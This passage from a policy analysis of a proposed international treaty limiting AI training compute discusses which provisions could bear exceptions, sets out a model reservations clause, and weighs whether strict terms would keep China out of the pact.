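The training limit can work with an exception for a particular run at a site that stays open to inspectors, but not with one for a country or an army, because the other parties would have no figure for how much training to expect.

The chip register must list every large cluster, but not everyone needs access to all of it. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement in 1991. Parties to a training pact could likewise give the addresses of military data centres only to a few cleared inspectors. They could also register the largest sites first. Scher and colleagues suggest allowing ten days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000, though they warn that a staged schedule gives states more time to hide chips.

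States can monitor chip use in different ways if they all have to switch off chips that can't be verified. Challenge inspections leave less room for exceptions. An inspected state might be allowed to cover equipment unrelated to AI, but a right to refuse or postpone the visit would give it time to remove evidence. Under both 2025 drafts, the inspected party has to approve the members of the inspection team. It could delay a visit by rejecting one name after another, so the parties should approve a list of inspectors in advance.

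Limits on research are harder to judge. The MIRI draft already permits work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if it does not advance general abilities. Exempting one country from the research limits would be much worse, because a better training method found there can spread everywhere. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection. The United States might well ask for this exemption on grounds of free speech. In 1979 its government tried to block a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy was constitutional. The pact could require every party to ban the research but let each choose how to enforce the ban, for instance through funding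 and employment rules.

Whistleblower protection combines several duties. An engineer needs only one safe country to flee to, so a party could opt out of granting asylum without much harm. If a party opted out of the ban on retaliation, its own engineers would stay silent. Almost any exception to a hotline provision would also do little harm.

| Provision | Can it bear an exception? | Acceptable form | What to refuse |
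|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Yes, for single runs | Vote, with a ceiling and an end date | Exemption for a country or its armed forces |
| Chip register | Only on who sees it and when | Confidential entries; staged deadlines | Uncounted chips |
| Use monitoring | Yes, on methods | Adapted inspections | Chips that run without effective checks |
| Challenge inspection | Barely | Covering unrelated equipment | A right to refuse or delay |
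| Research limits | Yes, by subject | Permitted applications in the text | Exemption for a country |
| Whistleblower protection | In part | Opt-out from granting asylum | Freedom to retaliate |
| Hotline | Yes | Optional protocol or reservation | Nothing in particular |

### A model clause

The following article would fit a pact among a few states, including the United States and China. It assumes that Annex C contains only detailed inspection procedures.

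The pact could prohibit reservations except to Annex C, and a reservation to that annex would fail unless every party accepted it in writing within sixty days. Until then, the state would apply the rest of the agreement provisionally. A ratification with a prohibited reservation would have no effect until the state withdrew the reservation, and a state that had left the pact could rejoin only without reservations. The pact could also let two-thirds of the parties, including the United States and China, authorise a named facility to exceed the training limit for a stated purpose, up to a stated number of FLOP and for no more than twelve months. The facility would have to remain open to inspection. A party could propose different inspection methods for a sensitive facility, but inspectors would always count its chips. If they could not confirm that no prohibited training was taking place, the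 party would have to switch the chips off until they could.

Paragraph 1 bars reservations to the cap, the register and the duty to admit inspectors, whatever name a state gives its statement. It allows some reservations on procedure, where a defence ministry may have a good reason to reject a particular camera or sensor.

Paragraph 2 keeps silence from counting as acceptance and holds the reserving state to the cap while it waits.

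The vote in paragraph 3 comes from the book draft, and the two vetoes come from the MIRI draft. The vetoes favor the two leading powers, but a large run that either one opposed could end the pact. The ceiling and the end date are limits that neither draft has. A narrow purpose also helps inspectors, who can compare it with the training data.

Paragraph 4 leaves the decision to the inspectors, and no council member can veto it. Under the same paragraph, a state whose law kept inspectors out of a military site would be in breach if it kept running the chips there. To use its military data centre, a government would have to find a method of inspection that the other governments trusted.

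Paragraph 5 prevents a state from joining with an invalid reservation and arguing years later that it was never bound. But it also keeps out a state that insists on the reservation, when a court might otherwise have held that state to the full treaty. Paragraph 6 prevents a state from withdrawing and rejoining with a new reservation, as Bolivia did.

### Would strict terms keep China out?

A clause this strict gives each party good grounds to rely on the others, but it could keep out a state the pact needs. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written with Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that put it permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had explained in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the weaker state could face annihilation in a war against a rival with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance.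 Salib (2026) concludes that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", probably through tighter restrictions on chips.

The 2025 drafts ban new training above the threshold but let owners keep running the models they already have. American companies have the strongest models, and Finke puts China about seven months behind. An equal cap of 10^24 FLOP would preserve that gap, so China could reasonably object to it even if it didn't want to cheat.

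Some Chinese commentators already see American proposals this way. After several heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that both its supporters and its opponents wanted to contain China. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), a column, recounts a conversation in Beijing in which the columnist's Chinese counterpart said of nuclear coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

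Many Americans distrust concessions to China just as much. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown because the United States had to stay ahead, and that the executive who had proposed it conceded that a verifiable limit with China might not be achievable. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements but uses its power to stop others from enforcing them. If that is right, it is a strong reason to refuse China any exemption from inspection, but a weaker reason to refuse it a larger training allowance at a site where inspectors work every day, because they could see whether China kept to the allowance.

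Negotiators could use such an allowance to let Chinese developers train one model, under inspection, to match the best American one. The right size for the allowance would be hard to set. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a developer with methods seven months newer needs about half as much computation for the same result. An allowance equal to the American figure could therefore put China ahead, and the United States would then have the same complaint about being behind.

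Salib's threat might bring China to the negotiations, but it may not be credible. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American technology controls as caught between deal-making with China and firm enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely than either. China has less to fear from throttling if it expects to buy the chips anyway. The threat would probably not invalidate the treaty, since Article 52 of the Vienna Convention covers the unlawful threat or use of force and does not mention economic pressure. But a government that joined under pressure would have a strong motive to look for exceptions afterwards.

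The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025 might fit a strict pact better. The cap would bind every national developer, with a standing exception only for a project that the United States and China backed together, so neither would come second. Finke argues that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any single member. He adds that if the pact required a particular state to take part, that state could hold up the project. A joint laboratory would also not remove the danger that worries Scher and colleagues most, because a system that nobody can control would be just as dangerous under joint ownership. They list a globally monitored project only as a possible condition for lifting the restrictions, alongside years of success in AI safety research.

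Exceptions that let a state do more training would be safer than exceptions from inspections. But China would be unlikely to open its military data centres to inspectors unless the United States did the same, and American legislators might find inspections of their own military's centres harder to accept than a higher training limit for China.
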